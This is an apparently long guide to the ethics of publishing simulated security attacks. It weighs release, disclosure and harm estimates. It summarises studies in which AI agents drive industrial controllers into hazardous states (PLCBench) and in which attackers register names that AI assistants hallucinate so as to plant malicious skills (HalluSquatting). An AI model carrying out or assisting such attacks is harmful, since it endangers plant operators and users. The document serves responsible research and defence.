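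Recognizing the risk didn't reliably lead to action. Of the 31 papers that recognized it, 77% reported no concrete countermeasure and 48% reported no countermeasure at all. Concrete countermeasures were more common in these papers than in the others (23% vs. 4%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the audit included too few papers to show that recognition makes no difference.

Happe and Cito also counted the papers again as charitably as they could. They assumed that every team that said nothing about releasing its code had withheld it to prevent abuse, and that anyone who protected the laboratory had implicitly recognized the dual-use risk. They also accepted general advice as a countermeasure. By this count, 96% of the papers recognized the risk and 70% had a countermeasure, which left 16 of the 54 with nothing that could count as protection for the public. The true figure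 for countermeasures is probably well below 70%, since researchers often keep code private for reasons unrelated to security.

The audit measures only what authors reported, and some may have warned a company or restricted their code without mentioning it. Happe did the first coding alone and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then coded the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement. This is a reasonable check, but it isn't the same as having two people code every paper independently.

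The 15% figure may also be a little unfair to the papers. Only one paper found a new vulnerability, so the others had none to disclose. Most of the papers appeared before the 2026 conference rules, so authors may be doing better now.

The results fit the suspicion that many authors stop considering ethics once they have secured the laboratory, although they don't show the authors' reasoning. Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change this much. An attack agent that runs only in an isolated laboratory, with no human participants and no new vulnerabilities, typically needs neither an ethics review nor disclosure to a vendor, so it can pass those checks without anyone asking how a criminal might use it. The 2027 IEEE S&P rule on new tools should help.

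### A precedent from drug discovery

Computer-only research has raised the same problem outside security. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that used machine learning to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. While preparing the talk, the company's researchers decided to find out what their software could do.

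The researchers had trained the software on molecules from a public database. It proposed new molecules and scored them with models that predict their effects. Normally, it rewarded molecules that seemed likely to act on a disease and penalized those that seemed toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead and steered the search toward compounds like the nerve agent VX.

In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the chosen threshold. They included VX and several other known chemical weapons, although the training data had contained none of these nerve agents. Other molecules were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so those predictions may be wrong.

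A list of the best candidates from the search could have helped someone make a weapon, and Urbina and colleagues described the method without publishing the molecules. Yet nobody was at risk during those six hours, and the search involved no human subjects, laboratory work or access to anyone else's systems, so by the standard of the simulation argument it raised no ethical question. The case is a clear counterexample to the idea that work done only on a computer can't be dangerous.

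The US federal policy on dual-use biological research issued in May 2024 mainly covered laboratory work with dangerous agents and toxins. It encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design such an agent, but didn't require them to. An executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing the policy, so researchers should check which version applies. The 2024 policy would not have covered a search for nerve agents, because those are chemical weapons.

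Having worked only on a computer is a weaker excuse in security research than in chemistry in several respects. Someone who wants to use a toxic molecule has to obtain the ingredients, make it and survive the process. Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while an off-the-shelf AI model costs very little to use or share. A working attack program is also closer to a finished weapon than a molecule on a list is, because the researchers have already shown that the program works, at least in their test environment.

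In other respects, software is the easier case. A company can repair a vulnerable program and send the update to millions of users, but no similar repair can make people resistant to a nerve agent. Most software attacks would also do far less damage than a chemical weapon. Happe and colleagues accordingly reserve their strictest proposal for the most serious capabilities. They suggest that if a model can sabotage critical infrastructure autonomously, researchers should test it only in isolation and should not publish it openly.

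### When simulation settles most of the question

Simulation settles most of the question when the attack would be hard to use outside the simulator. *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (Tossa, Madrigal et al., 2026) models a day of operation on a standard 14-bus test grid and compares three ways of interfering with its data. An attacker who read the paper would learn which kind of interference distorted the model most, but would still have to get into a real grid's communications and find out how that grid works. A brief explanation of this would be enough for an ethics statement.

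Wong and colleagues are in nearly as strong a position. They justify their work by saying that, to the best of their knowledge, no deployed system uses the driving programs they attacked. This is a better argument than saying only that the work ran in a simulator, because it concerns the people who might get hurt later. It could stop being true if a company adopted one of the programs, and the method for creating the images may work on other models. A sentence on each point would have been useful.

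The answer is less clear when the weakness lies in a general design. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) attacks a method that cars use to combine what their sensors detect. One participant misleads the others by sending false data. The paper uses simulated and research data, and argues that the weakness belongs to the design, not to any particular product. So there are probably few victims for now, and developers can still change the design cheaply. But any future product that uses the design may have the same weakness. The paper also presents a defense that detects between 58% and 99% of the attacks, and the researchers plan to consult the maintainers of the research software before releasing code.

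Testing only in simulation does little to settle the ethical question when the target is a faithful copy of something people already use. The pacemaker team tested a copy of the device's software, and Zhu and colleagues' sandboxes contained agent products that anyone can install. For the attack to work, a user would still have to install several malicious skills together, but Zhu and colleagues note that people often install a whole set from one developer.

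Running only in simulation does the least to settle the ethical question for a general-purpose attack tool such as CyberEvolver, which adapts to whatever target it faces. The sandbox exercises only measured that ability, and anyone who has the tool can choose a different target.

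## Limiting misuse through release and disclosure

Isolating an experiment doesn't protect people once the research is published, so authors who want to prevent later misuse have to consider what they release and whom they warn. They can publish some material and withhold the rest. For example, the pacemaker team could describe the weakness in its paper, give the attack code only to the manufacturer, and keep its logs private.

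### What each part of a study gives away

| Part | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains | What someone checking the result gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Knowledge that a weakness exists and is worth pursuing | A reason to act | A claim to test, but no means of testing it |
| Method | A plan that a skilled person can rebuild | A way to look for the same weakness in other products | A chance to spot faulty reasoning or try an independent replication |
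| Source code | A working tool | A way to confirm that a repair works | The most direct check, which can also reveal bugs behind the result |
| Prompts | Instructions that may work immediately on a public AI model | Examples for testing filters | The means to repeat an AI experiment, if the same model is still available |
| Trained model | The capability itself | A realistic opponent to practice against | A way to repeat the measurements without retraining |
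| Logs of successful runs | The exact steps and settings that worked | Traces to use in detecting similar attacks | Evidence that the reported successes happened |
| Defensive tools | A detector to practice evading | Protection they can install | A test of the claimed protection |

In research on AI agents, prompts can be nearly as useful to an attacker as code. Happe and colleagues compare building an attack agent to teaching students how to break into systems, because the prompts introduce the model to tactics and techniques. A team that withholds its code but publishes every prompt may therefore be keeping very little from an attacker.

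A trained model is especially hard to control after release. Happe and colleagues note that if a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public, users can remove its safeguards. Someone with the source code of an attack tool can likewise delete any built-in limits.

### Choosing how to release

Full release suits a study that adds little to what attackers can already do, or that describes a weakness users have already fixed. Supporters of full disclosure argue that it forces defenders to act. But this pressure helps only if defenders can respond in time. If the flaw were in a pacemaker, for example, some patients would still be waiting for the update when the details were published.

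Redacted release leaves out the parts that would save an attacker the most work. It protects people only if those parts are hard to rebuild from the paper, and AI is making them easier to rebuild. *LockForge* (2025) describes AI agents that write code for logic locking, a way of protecting chip designs with a secret key, from papers that have no public code. Uploading a paper and asking a model to write the code failed for recent schemes because details were scattered through the papers, and settings and test data were missing. LockForge instead splits the work into supervised stages and gives them to specialized agents.

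*RepLLM* (2025) applies a similar approach to networking papers, using agents that run the code they write and fix its errors. Neither project set out to recreate attacks, so the evidence is indirect, but AI models have improved since 2025. Leaving out settings and test data probably delays a determined attacker more than it stops one.

Delaying a paper's release helps when someone is preparing a repair and will finish it. Authors can ask USENIX to withhold an accepted paper until the symposium opens, which could delay a paper from the first 2027 submission cycle by almost seven months. That is long enough for many software updates, but perhaps not for repairing an implant.

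Delaying release fails if an attacker discovers the weakness independently, and the delay has no clear end if nobody is working on a fix. Happe and colleagues point out that someone who builds a tool for one specific flaw can wait for the patch. No single vendor's patch would make it safe to release an agent that looks for its own way into any system.

Gated release, which ACM suggested for the data-linking tool in its case study, works when the people who need the material are easy to identify and someone has time to check them. One careless recipient can defeat it by leaking a copy. The owner of an AI model can avoid that risk by keeping the model on its own servers and monitoring approved users' requests.

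Such controls can also shut out defenders. Happe and colleagues report that Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Opus's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face switched to a model with public weights.

Releasing nothing makes sense when an attack could cause severe harm and no defense exists. But other people may find the same weakness, and outsiders can't check research they never see. Researchers should still privately warn anyone who could reduce the danger.

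### What PLCBench kept back

In PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues gave AI agents network access to controllers made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Each agent had to push a simulated process, such as the water level in a tank, into a hazardous state and keep it there for 30 seconds. Agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs.

The team plans to release the testing framework, the process models, edited prompts, the outcome of every run, and a software-only version of the experiment. It is withholding runnable attack scripts, the exact command sequences that succeeded, and full logs of runs against specific controllers.

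The paper prints short timelines instead of five full logs. In one, GPT 5.5 found the controller's service at step 2, read data from it at step 3, changed a value that affected the process at step 8 and achieved the objective at step 48. The timeline shows how fast the attack progressed without revealing which value the agent changed.

Once the material is released, readers should be able to check much of the work. An appendix matches the main results to data files, so anyone could recount the 75 successes. The scoring followed fixed rules and used independently recorded evidence, not the agents' own accounts. But without the raw commands, readers can't confirm that a particular run on a real controller happened as reported.

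The software-only version fills only part of this gap. Agents gained control of the process in all 60 software runs, compared with 137 of the 240 runs on real controllers, probably because they didn't have to work out each manufacturer's protocol in software. Readers can use the software to test the later stages of the attack, but not communication with a real controller, the stage at which 98 runs failed.

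The redaction keeps useful connection settings from attackers. Only 24 of 120 runs on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers obtained valid data, so a log of a successful run would reveal settings that most agents never found.

The agents started without an attack procedure, and at least one run succeeded for each combination of controller and process, so someone with the released framework and a capable model could probably generate new command sequences. Zhou and colleagues concede that the prompts and process models could make an attack easier to assemble. Their redactions are worthwhile because they slow misuse, but reviewers shouldn't assume they make it impossible.

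### What the HalluSquatting study kept back

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied an attack they call HalluSquatting. When someone asks an AI assistant to download a popular program by name, the assistant may guess the wrong address. An attacker can predict that address, register it and put malicious instructions there. In one test, the AI assistant OpenClaw had to install the second-most-downloaded add-on, or "skill", from the ClawHub marketplace. It chose the same unregistered name in 38 of 40 attempts.

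The study went beyond simulation. With approval from an ethics board, the team registered some of the guessed names on GitHub and ClawHub and put harmless copies of the original programs there, so a stranger who downloaded one would still get what they wanted. The team added malicious code only to copies on its own test machine.

Spira and colleagues refuse to release the malicious skill because it is "a highly effective attack tool". But their paper includes the original part of the attack: the procedure for finding names, the prompts and many of the names that worked. The malicious skill sends the user's messages to an attacker or hands over control of the computer, and criminals already have programs that do both. Withholding it has some value because disguising the code well enough to fool an AI assistant takes some expertise, but most of what an attacker would need is in the paper.

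Readers who can get the same version of the assistant can check its guesses by repeating the prompts. For one program, an older version of the coding assistant Cursor CLI guessed wrong in 65% to 75% of runs. A newer version guessed wrong in about 6% of runs when asked directly to download the program, but in 90% when asked to print the command for downloading it.

The success rates for the malicious code are harder to check because a reader would have to write a substitute, which an assistant might detect if it were less well disguised than the original.

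Because Spira and colleagues used harmless copies, they also couldn't test whether the platforms' malware scanners would stop a real attack. ClawHub told them that its checks block malicious releases. They cite research in which others easily evaded such scanners, and a report of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which make it plausible that their attack would get through.

### The conflict with open-science rules

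Either team would have to justify what it left out at USENIX Security. Under the 2026 rules, authors had to share their artifacts (the code, data and other material behind a paper) when they submitted it, or explain why they couldn't. USENIX allows authors to withhold an attack method until defenders have deployed a defense.

The reviewers decide whether the explanation is good enough. If they reject it, the authors must share the material or their paper will not be published, according to USENIX's call for artifacts. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* states the penalty but not the exceptions, so an author who reads only that page could wrongly conclude that release is always required.

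The call for artifacts also prevents authors from withholding everything because one file is dangerous. They can put sensitive material in a restricted-access repository, but must make the rest public. If they restrict material that isn't sensitive, the conference withdraws its acceptance. PLCBench lists what it will release and what it won't, which fits this rule much better than saying that the code is "withheld for security reasons."

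Security researchers face pressure to share their code, for good reasons. An attack may succeed only because of a bug in the test program, which outsiders can't find unless they can see the code. Defenders need working attacks to test their fixes. Researchers can also use danger as an excuse to withhold code that is untidy or doesn't work.

Criminals as well as scientists can use a public repository, and the scientific benefits may be smaller than the rules suggest. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research*, write that conferences' efforts have made artifacts better and more available but have not yet increased reuse. All the top security conferences now have artifact policies, but Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, note that the large-scale effects remain mostly unexplored. If few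 researchers build on a published attack tool, the main scientific reason to share it is to let someone check the result, which a few trusted people can do privately.

USENIX already has at least two evaluators examine each artifact in confidence, and they may not keep any part of it afterwards. They can certify that the results are reproducible even if the public never sees the code. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to show reviewers their dangerous artifacts if at all possible, and to state which ones will stay private. Private review seems the best compromise for most attack tools, although later readers have to trust a one-time check, and each additional person with a copy could leak it.

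The 2027 rules still require an open-science appendix but no longer require an ethics appendix. Oddly, this means authors must explain why they withhold an attack tool but may not have to explain why they publish one. Authors should explain a decision to publish too.

In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks authors both to control access to models with a high risk of misuse and to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. Authors can usually do both, because NeurIPS lists source code among the things this information "can include" but does not require it.

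### Whom to notify when there is no new flaw

Coordinated disclosure normally begins with a flaw in someone's product, but many simulated studies find none. Zhou and colleagues used documented functions of the controllers, claimed no new vulnerability and did not present vendor coordination as one of their safeguards. This is defensible, since there was no flaw for the vendors to patch. Still, someone may be able to make an attack harder even when every product works as designed, and the authors should work out who that is:

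- Vendors, if the attack depends on a default setting or a documented function. A controller manufacturer could ship its products with stricter access settings.
- Operators, if the remedy lies in how they run the system, as it did for the 5G network in the drone study.
- Standards bodies, if the weakness is in a protocol or design that many companies will use.
- Model providers, if a commercial AI model carried out the attack. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 achieved the objective in 38 of the 40 runs in which it gained control of the process. OpenAI could use that result to improve its safeguards or look for similar requests.

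If a problem affects many organizations, USENIX suggests involving a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A team that attacked only a system it invented may have nobody to notify, and can say so in a sentence.

Some warnings will have little effect. Spira and colleagues print replies from ten companies and projects. Seven called the report out of scope, ineligible for a reward or not a vulnerability. GitHub, for example, replied that people are supposed to be able to register available names. Anthropic and xAI each redirected the team to another address for reporting problems with model behavior.

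ClawHub, by contrast, agreed that the guessed names were a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. The refusals are weak evidence that the attack is harmless, because bug bounty programs have narrow rules about which reports qualify. Authors should try to reach whoever can change the relevant part of the system, even if they don't run one.

Authors also need to be precise about whom they told. Spira and colleagues say in their introduction that they informed the affected vendors before publication, but their ethics section lists Windsurf and Copilot among those they still intended to inform. Windsurf was the most vulnerable coding assistant they tested, running their malicious code in 65% of attempts. USENIX asks authors to state whom they notified and what resulted, which would expose this kind of inconsistency.

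A warning also takes up the recipient's time. Happe and colleagues describe how AI-generated reports overwhelmed the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, who stopped paying for bug reports in early 2026. If the team has no specific flaw to report, a page should be enough to explain what it tested, what it will publish and what the recipient could change.

### Defensive advice

Attack papers often end with advice to update software, monitor networks and train staff. This is sensible, but most defenders have heard it before, and it may not address the attack. Software updates alone would probably not have stopped the agents in PLCBench, for instance, because the agents used the controllers' intended functions.

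Advice is more useful when it specifies who should change what, and which step of the attack the change would interrupt. Zhou and colleagues base their advice on where the agents succeeded and failed. In the water tank test, emergency drainage started when the tank was 90% full, but the hazardous range began at 85%. Agents kept the level in that range in 25 of the 34 runs in which they gained control, so operators should protect against the whole range, not only its extreme.

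Zhou and colleagues also recommend keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change settings. In a comparison on two of the controllers, agents that gained control went on to succeed 64% of the time when given more detailed data, compared with 44% when given less. But they acknowledge that they didn't test any of their proposed defenses. A plant operator should try these measures in a test environment first, since a rule that blocks an attacker's commands might also block an engineer's in an emergency.

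Spira and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to reword the file ClawHub provides to tell AI assistants how to install skills. After the change, six AI models chose the wrong name for one skill in 28% of trials, down from 80%, though Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the wrong name every time.

They also advise developers to make assistants search for a program before downloading it. Their tests on GitHub programs support this advice, but searching may not be enough on ClawHub. For three skills with Chinese documentation, an English search ranked the team's own copy first and left the genuine skill out of the top ten results. ClawHub would need to fix its search or reserve the likely wrong names.

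## Weighing harms and benefits, with a worked case

Withholding code, warning a manufacturer and delaying a paper all have drawbacks, so authors need a way to decide whether a particular release would do more good than harm. An invented case shows how they might do this.

A university team has developed a method for making delivery drones misjudge where they can safely land. The team tested the method only in a simulator, on a copy of a navigation component that two manufacturers use in drones already on sale. It has a draft paper, working attack code and logs of its simulated flights, and has told nobody outside the university.

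### Who could be affected

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues) separates direct stakeholders, who are involved in the research process, from indirect ones, who may feel its consequences later. It also lists typical direct stakeholders for each research method. For simulation, these are simulated users, designers of real-world systems, and policymakers. Simulated users can't get hurt, but a simulated study can still affect the designers and policymakers, who are real people.

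The guide has no worked example of a simulated attack. The drone team therefore has to adapt the general list:

| Stakeholder | Link | Possible harm from publication | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Direct | Legal threats, blame for misuse | Credit for the paper |
| Manufacturers | Direct | Repair costs, bad publicity | Knowing what to repair |
| Delivery companies | Indirect | Lost drones and parcels | A reason to change routes or demand a fix |
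| People under the routes | Indirect | Injury from a misled drone | Safer drones after a fix |
| Patients who receive medicine by drone | Indirect | Missed deliveries, or loss of the service | A more reliable service after a fix |
| Criminals | Indirect | Harder attacks after a fix | A method, and perhaps a tool |
| Aviation regulator | Indirect | Pressure to act before it has enough evidence | Evidence for safety rules |
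| Other researchers | Indirect | Responsibility for any misuse of their own follow-up work | A result to check and build on |

The team could easily overlook the patients, because it would notice them only after asking how delivery companies might respond to a warning and realizing that some might ground their drones. This is why Davis and colleagues recommend repeating the stakeholder analysis as the work proceeds.

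They also warn that ethics requirements must not discourage research on attackers, and they want reviewers to assess harms to real stakeholders, not "overblown hypothetical ones". In this case, a parcel thief is a realistic adversary, but a general loss of public faith in aviation probably isn't worth including.

### Applying the Code

The stakeholder table covers most of the Consider step in ACM's CARE method. The team still needs other facts, such as whether the drones on sale use the same version of the component and whether anyone has already tried the attack.

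Principle 1.2 is the most relevant in the Analyze step. As with the pacemaker attack, the team should justify building the code and minimize the harm it could do. Principle 1.1 gives extra weight to the patients if they have no other way to get their medicine, and 1.3 requires the team to be open about what the simulator left out.

Under Principle 2.6, ACM also expects computing professionals to work only within their competence and to disclose any lack of necessary expertise. The principle mainly concerns assignments from an employer or client, but the reasoning applies here. The team understands navigation software but knows little about aviation safety, so it should ask a safety engineer how often a misled drone would injure someone.

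The Review step produces four options: say nothing, tell the manufacturers privately, publish the paper with gated access to the code, or release everything. The team can evaluate them by estimating how many attacks would follow from each.

### Counting the incidents

All figures in this estimate are fictional. An incident is an attack that makes a real drone crash or land in the wrong place, and the estimate covers five years.

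If the team says nothing, criminals may still discover the method themselves. Suppose this leads to 0.5 incidents a year, or 2.5 over five years. Full release raises the rate to 0.7 a year. If the manufacturers adopt a fix after two years, the rate then falls to 0.1. Gated release raises the rate only to 0.55, because criminals can read about the weakness but most of them can't get the code.

| Option | If manufacturers adopt a fix | If they never do |
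|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Does not apply | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Full release | (2 × 0.7) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.7 | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 |
| Gated release | (2 × 0.55) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.4 | 5 × 0.55 = 2.75 |

Let *p* be the chance that the manufacturers adopt a fix. The expected number of incidents after full release is 1.7*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*), or 3.5 − 1.8*p*. This is less than 2.5 when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 56%. For gated release, the expected number is 2.75 − 1.35*p*, which is less than 2.5 when *p* is greater than 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 19%.

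So each threshold is the number of extra incidents a release causes if no fix arrives, divided by the number a fix would prevent.

If a fix is equally likely under gated and full release, gated release always leads to fewer incidents. Full release can do better only if it puts much more pressure on the manufacturers. For example, if the chance of a fix is 30% under gated release, it would have to be more than 64% under full release.

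*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines inputs like these. The rate without publication depends on whether attackers could discover the method and share it with each other. The increase after publication depends on whether attackers would read the paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most from a paper are skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it.

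How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, because a patch may take only weeks to write and can spread automatically. They contrast this with a 2003 paper on how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher who published it knew of no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up the master-key system. The drone case probably falls between these two, because the manufacturers can send out an update but may have to redesign the component first.

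Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude from the estimate the common argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, each could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The drone team can count criminals' own discoveries in its 0.5 incidents a year, but shouldn't add attacks that would follow from a rival's paper.

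### Where the simulator enters the sum

The calculation leaves out where the experiment took place because the experiment is over by the time the team decides about publication, and any harm it caused is the same under every option. The simulator affects the result only through its fidelity, which changes both how much attackers gain and how likely the manufacturers are to act.

Two studies of real products suggest why manufacturers might respond to better evidence. *VulCoCo* (2025) reported copies of known vulnerable code to open-source projects. Some maintainers rejected or ignored the proposed fixes without a full demonstration that an attacker could exploit their own project. In *RollBack* (2022), a study of car keys, the researchers expected manufacturers to ask first which vehicles were vulnerable, so they kept testing until they could show that the problem affected several keyless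 entry systems. A drone manufacturer might likewise dismiss a result from a crude simulator.

Suppose the simulator is crude, so full release raises the rate only to 0.55 incidents a year, but the chance of a fix is just 10%. The expected total is about 2.6, slightly worse than saying nothing. With a faithful simulator, the rate might rise to 0.7 and the chance of a fix to 60%, for a total of about 2.4, so publishing the more dangerous attack would be slightly better. But if the faithful simulation led the manufacturers to issue a fix only 40% of the time, the total would be about 2.8.

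A reviewer therefore needs to know how closely the simulator matches the drones on sale and whether the result would convince anyone to repair them.

### How fragile the answer is

Small changes to the inputs move the thresholds a long way. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone:

| Assumption | Chance of a fix needed for full release | Chance needed for gated release |
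|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 56% | 19% |
| The fix takes one year | 42% | 14% |
| The fix takes three years | 83% | 28% |
| The fix leaves 0.2 incidents a year | 67% | 24% |
| 0.8 incidents a year without release; each release adds the same as before | 37% | 11% |
| Each release adds half as many incidents a year | 33% | 10% |
| Each release adds twice as many incidents a year | 83% | 33% |

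If full release raised the rate above 1.1 incidents a year, even a guaranteed fix after two years wouldn't make up for it.

The estimate also counts a stolen parcel and an injured child as one incident each. This could skew the comparison, because the mix of incidents may differ between options. A public tool might attract people who want to hurt someone, while criminals who find the method themselves might mostly be thieves.

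Real data can narrow the range of some inputs, but not by much. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) reported one type of flaw to many projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, but only 14% of the notified projects patched it. Many of the notified projects were no longer maintained. By contrast, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that maintainers gave a high-priority fix to 33 of 53 flaws (62%) reported in programs that connect AI models to outside tools.

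Full and gated release would both reduce the number of drone incidents at 62%, but neither would at 14%. A drone manufacturer has paying customers and a regulator, so it may be more responsive than a volunteer who has abandoned a project, but the team has no direct evidence of this.

The two-year wait may be too pessimistic. A November 2026 review of AI in vulnerability research, also titled *SoK*, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. If the drone manufacturers took four months, the thresholds would fall to about 36% for full release and 12% for gated release. The manufacturers would probably need longer, though, to test an update for flight safety.

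The assumption that publication adds incidents may also be wrong. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread further but didn't change their total volume. If the same were true of drones, full release would make incidents happen sooner without adding any, and even a small chance of a fix could make it better than saying nothing. However, the study covered only flaws that had been disclosed in some form, so it doesn't show what happens when researchers keep a flaw entirely to themselves.

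### Telling the manufacturers privately

The comparison so far has favored publication too much, because the only alternative considered was saying nothing. The team could instead tell the manufacturers without publishing. The rate would then stay at 0.5 incidents a year until a fix arrived, for a total of 1.3 incidents with a fix and 2.5 without one. Any chance of a fix makes this better than silence, assuming the warning doesn't leak.

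| Chance of a fix | Say nothing | Tell manufacturers only | Gated release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 62% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Private reporting leads to the fewest incidents in both rows. To justify publication on these figures, the team has to argue that publishing would make a fix more likely than reporting privately would.

There is some evidence for this. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that held throughout the period, a 20% chance of a fix would rise to about 43% (1 − 0.8^2.5). The expected totals would then be 2.26 incidents for private reporting, 2.17 for gated release and 2.73 for full release.

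Gated release comes out ahead by less than a tenth of an incident over five years, far less than the uncertainty in the inputs. Arora and colleagues' result may also not apply to drones, because they studied ordinary software more than a decade ago. But full release does clearly worse here, and it would do worse than private reporting at any starting chance if the same multiplier applied.

Private reporting can also fail because nobody responds. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes an attempt to warn services that were leaking users' data through links in text messages. The researchers couldn't find a working contact for 27 of them. One manager listened to an explanation by phone and promised to follow up, but never did. Even so, the paper estimates that the resulting repairs reduced the risk for at least 120 million users.

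A deadline can put pressure on manufacturers without immediately helping attackers. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this with a planner who chooses how long a vendor has before disclosure. Suppose the drone team warns the manufacturers now and promises a gated release in two years. The expected total is 1.3 incidents with a fix and 2.65 without. The deadline does better than private reporting alone if it raises the chance of a fix from 20% to at least 29%. If the chance rises to 43%, the expected total is 2.07, the lowest of any option.

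Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) use invented dilemmas in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* to show that the manufacturers' attitude can reverse the answer. In one, a flaw threatens the retirement savings of a company's ten million users, and the company needs six months to repair it. Criminals would attack three months after publication, or after a year if nobody publishes. If the researchers tell a responsible company first, it finishes the repair before the attacks begin, but if they publish first, users face three months of attacks.

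In another version, the company ignores private warnings and would block publication with a lawsuit. It would start the repair only once attacks began, so telling it first leads to six months of attacks, and publishing first is better. If the researchers don't know which kind of company they face, the two choices lead to the same expected exposure when there is a 50% chance that the company is irresponsible. The drone team should therefore find out how its two manufacturers have treated earlier reports.

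### When a sum doesn't settle the matter

Counting incidents is a form of consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its results. In deontological ethics, it depends instead on people's duties and the rights others hold against them. Kohno and colleagues use a dilemma about a medical implant to show how the two approaches can conflict.

Researchers find a flaw in a wireless implant that extends patients' lives by an average of ten years. The manufacturer has gone bankrupt and nobody can update the software. About 85,000 people in the United States have the device, and doctors are still implanting the remaining stock. Kohno and colleagues stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and that other researchers would learn nothing from it.

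If the researchers disclose the flaw, some patients may refuse the implant or have it removed, and die sooner. Others may keep it and live in fear. If only consequences matter, the researchers should stay silent, because disclosure does only harm. But patients have a right to informed consent, which they can't exercise if the researchers hide a defect from them. Under an ethics of rights and duties, the researchers should therefore disclose the flaw, even if most patients would rather not know.

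Real cases are rarely this simple. Kohno and colleagues expect that researchers would involve the US medical regulator and work with doctors to explain the risk without causing alarm. They also set aside rule utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism in which an act is right if it follows the general rule that would have the best results. A rule that researchers must always tell patients about defects might have good results overall, even if following it did harm in this case.

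In the drone case, rights support some kinds of publication and count against others. Suppose full release leads to a fix. Compared with silence, it causes 0.4 more incidents in the first two years and prevents 1.2 in the next three. The calculation subtracts one figure from the other, but the people hurt early may not be the people saved later, and those hurt early never agreed to the risk. A critic could object on grounds of rights that the team is using them as a means of protecting others.

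But people also have a claim to know about a danger they could avoid. A hospital that sends medicine by drone can't arrange a backup if nobody tells it about the weakness. Principle 1.1 of the ACM Code supports this claim too, because it includes protecting "each individual's right to autonomy." If the manufacturers do nothing, keeping the weakness private forever denies the hospital that choice. The right to know is therefore a strong reason to publish a warning. It only weakly supports publishing attack code, because the hospital doesn't need the code to decide whether to arrange a backup.

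The two approaches would give different answers if, say, gated release raised the chance of a fix only from 20% to 30%. Gated release would then lead to about 2.35 incidents, compared with 2.26 for private reporting. Private reporting would have slightly better consequences, but the hospital's right to know would still support a public warning.

When this happens, Kohno and colleagues advise authors to present the reasoning under both approaches and explain their final choice, and USENIX asks for the same explanation. The drone team could write: "We estimate that telling only the manufacturers would lead to slightly fewer attacks. We published a warning anyway, because hospitals could not otherwise decide whether to rely on these drones. We restricted the code because hospitals do not need it." A reader who disagrees can then say whether they dispute the estimate or the weight the team gave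 to the right to know.

Kohno and colleagues also suggest a method for preparing this reasoning that they call ethics modeling. Before deciding, researchers should list what is at stake for each stakeholder, then the harms, benefits and rights involved in each possible decision. They should do this once assuming that attackers appear and once assuming that they don't.

They should also declare what they stand to gain. One of Kohno and colleagues' dilemmas involves a doctoral student who can't graduate on time if a company blocks publication. If someone on the drone team is in that position, a two-year delay may seem less reasonable to the team than it would to an outsider.

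### The two decisions

The team was right to do the research. Two manufacturers sell drones with the component, so they could use the results, and a test on real drones could have injured someone. If the team had learned beforehand that both manufacturers already knew about the weakness and were replacing the component, it should have dropped the project, because the study would have produced an attack without telling them much.

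The team should warn both manufacturers and the regulator now. It should publish the paper when the fix is in place or after two years, whichever comes first, and give the code only to approved people. This plan comes out slightly ahead in the estimate. It also respects the hospital's right to know, although the hospital may have to wait for the warning.

The team should abandon the gated release if the manufacturers show that nobody can repair the drones. Releasing the method would then only add incidents, so the team should warn delivery companies and hospitals without explaining how the attack works. Evidence that criminals were already using the method would be a reason to publish sooner, because attackers would have less to gain from the paper and delivery companies would need the warning immediately.

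## Writing and reviewing the ethics statement

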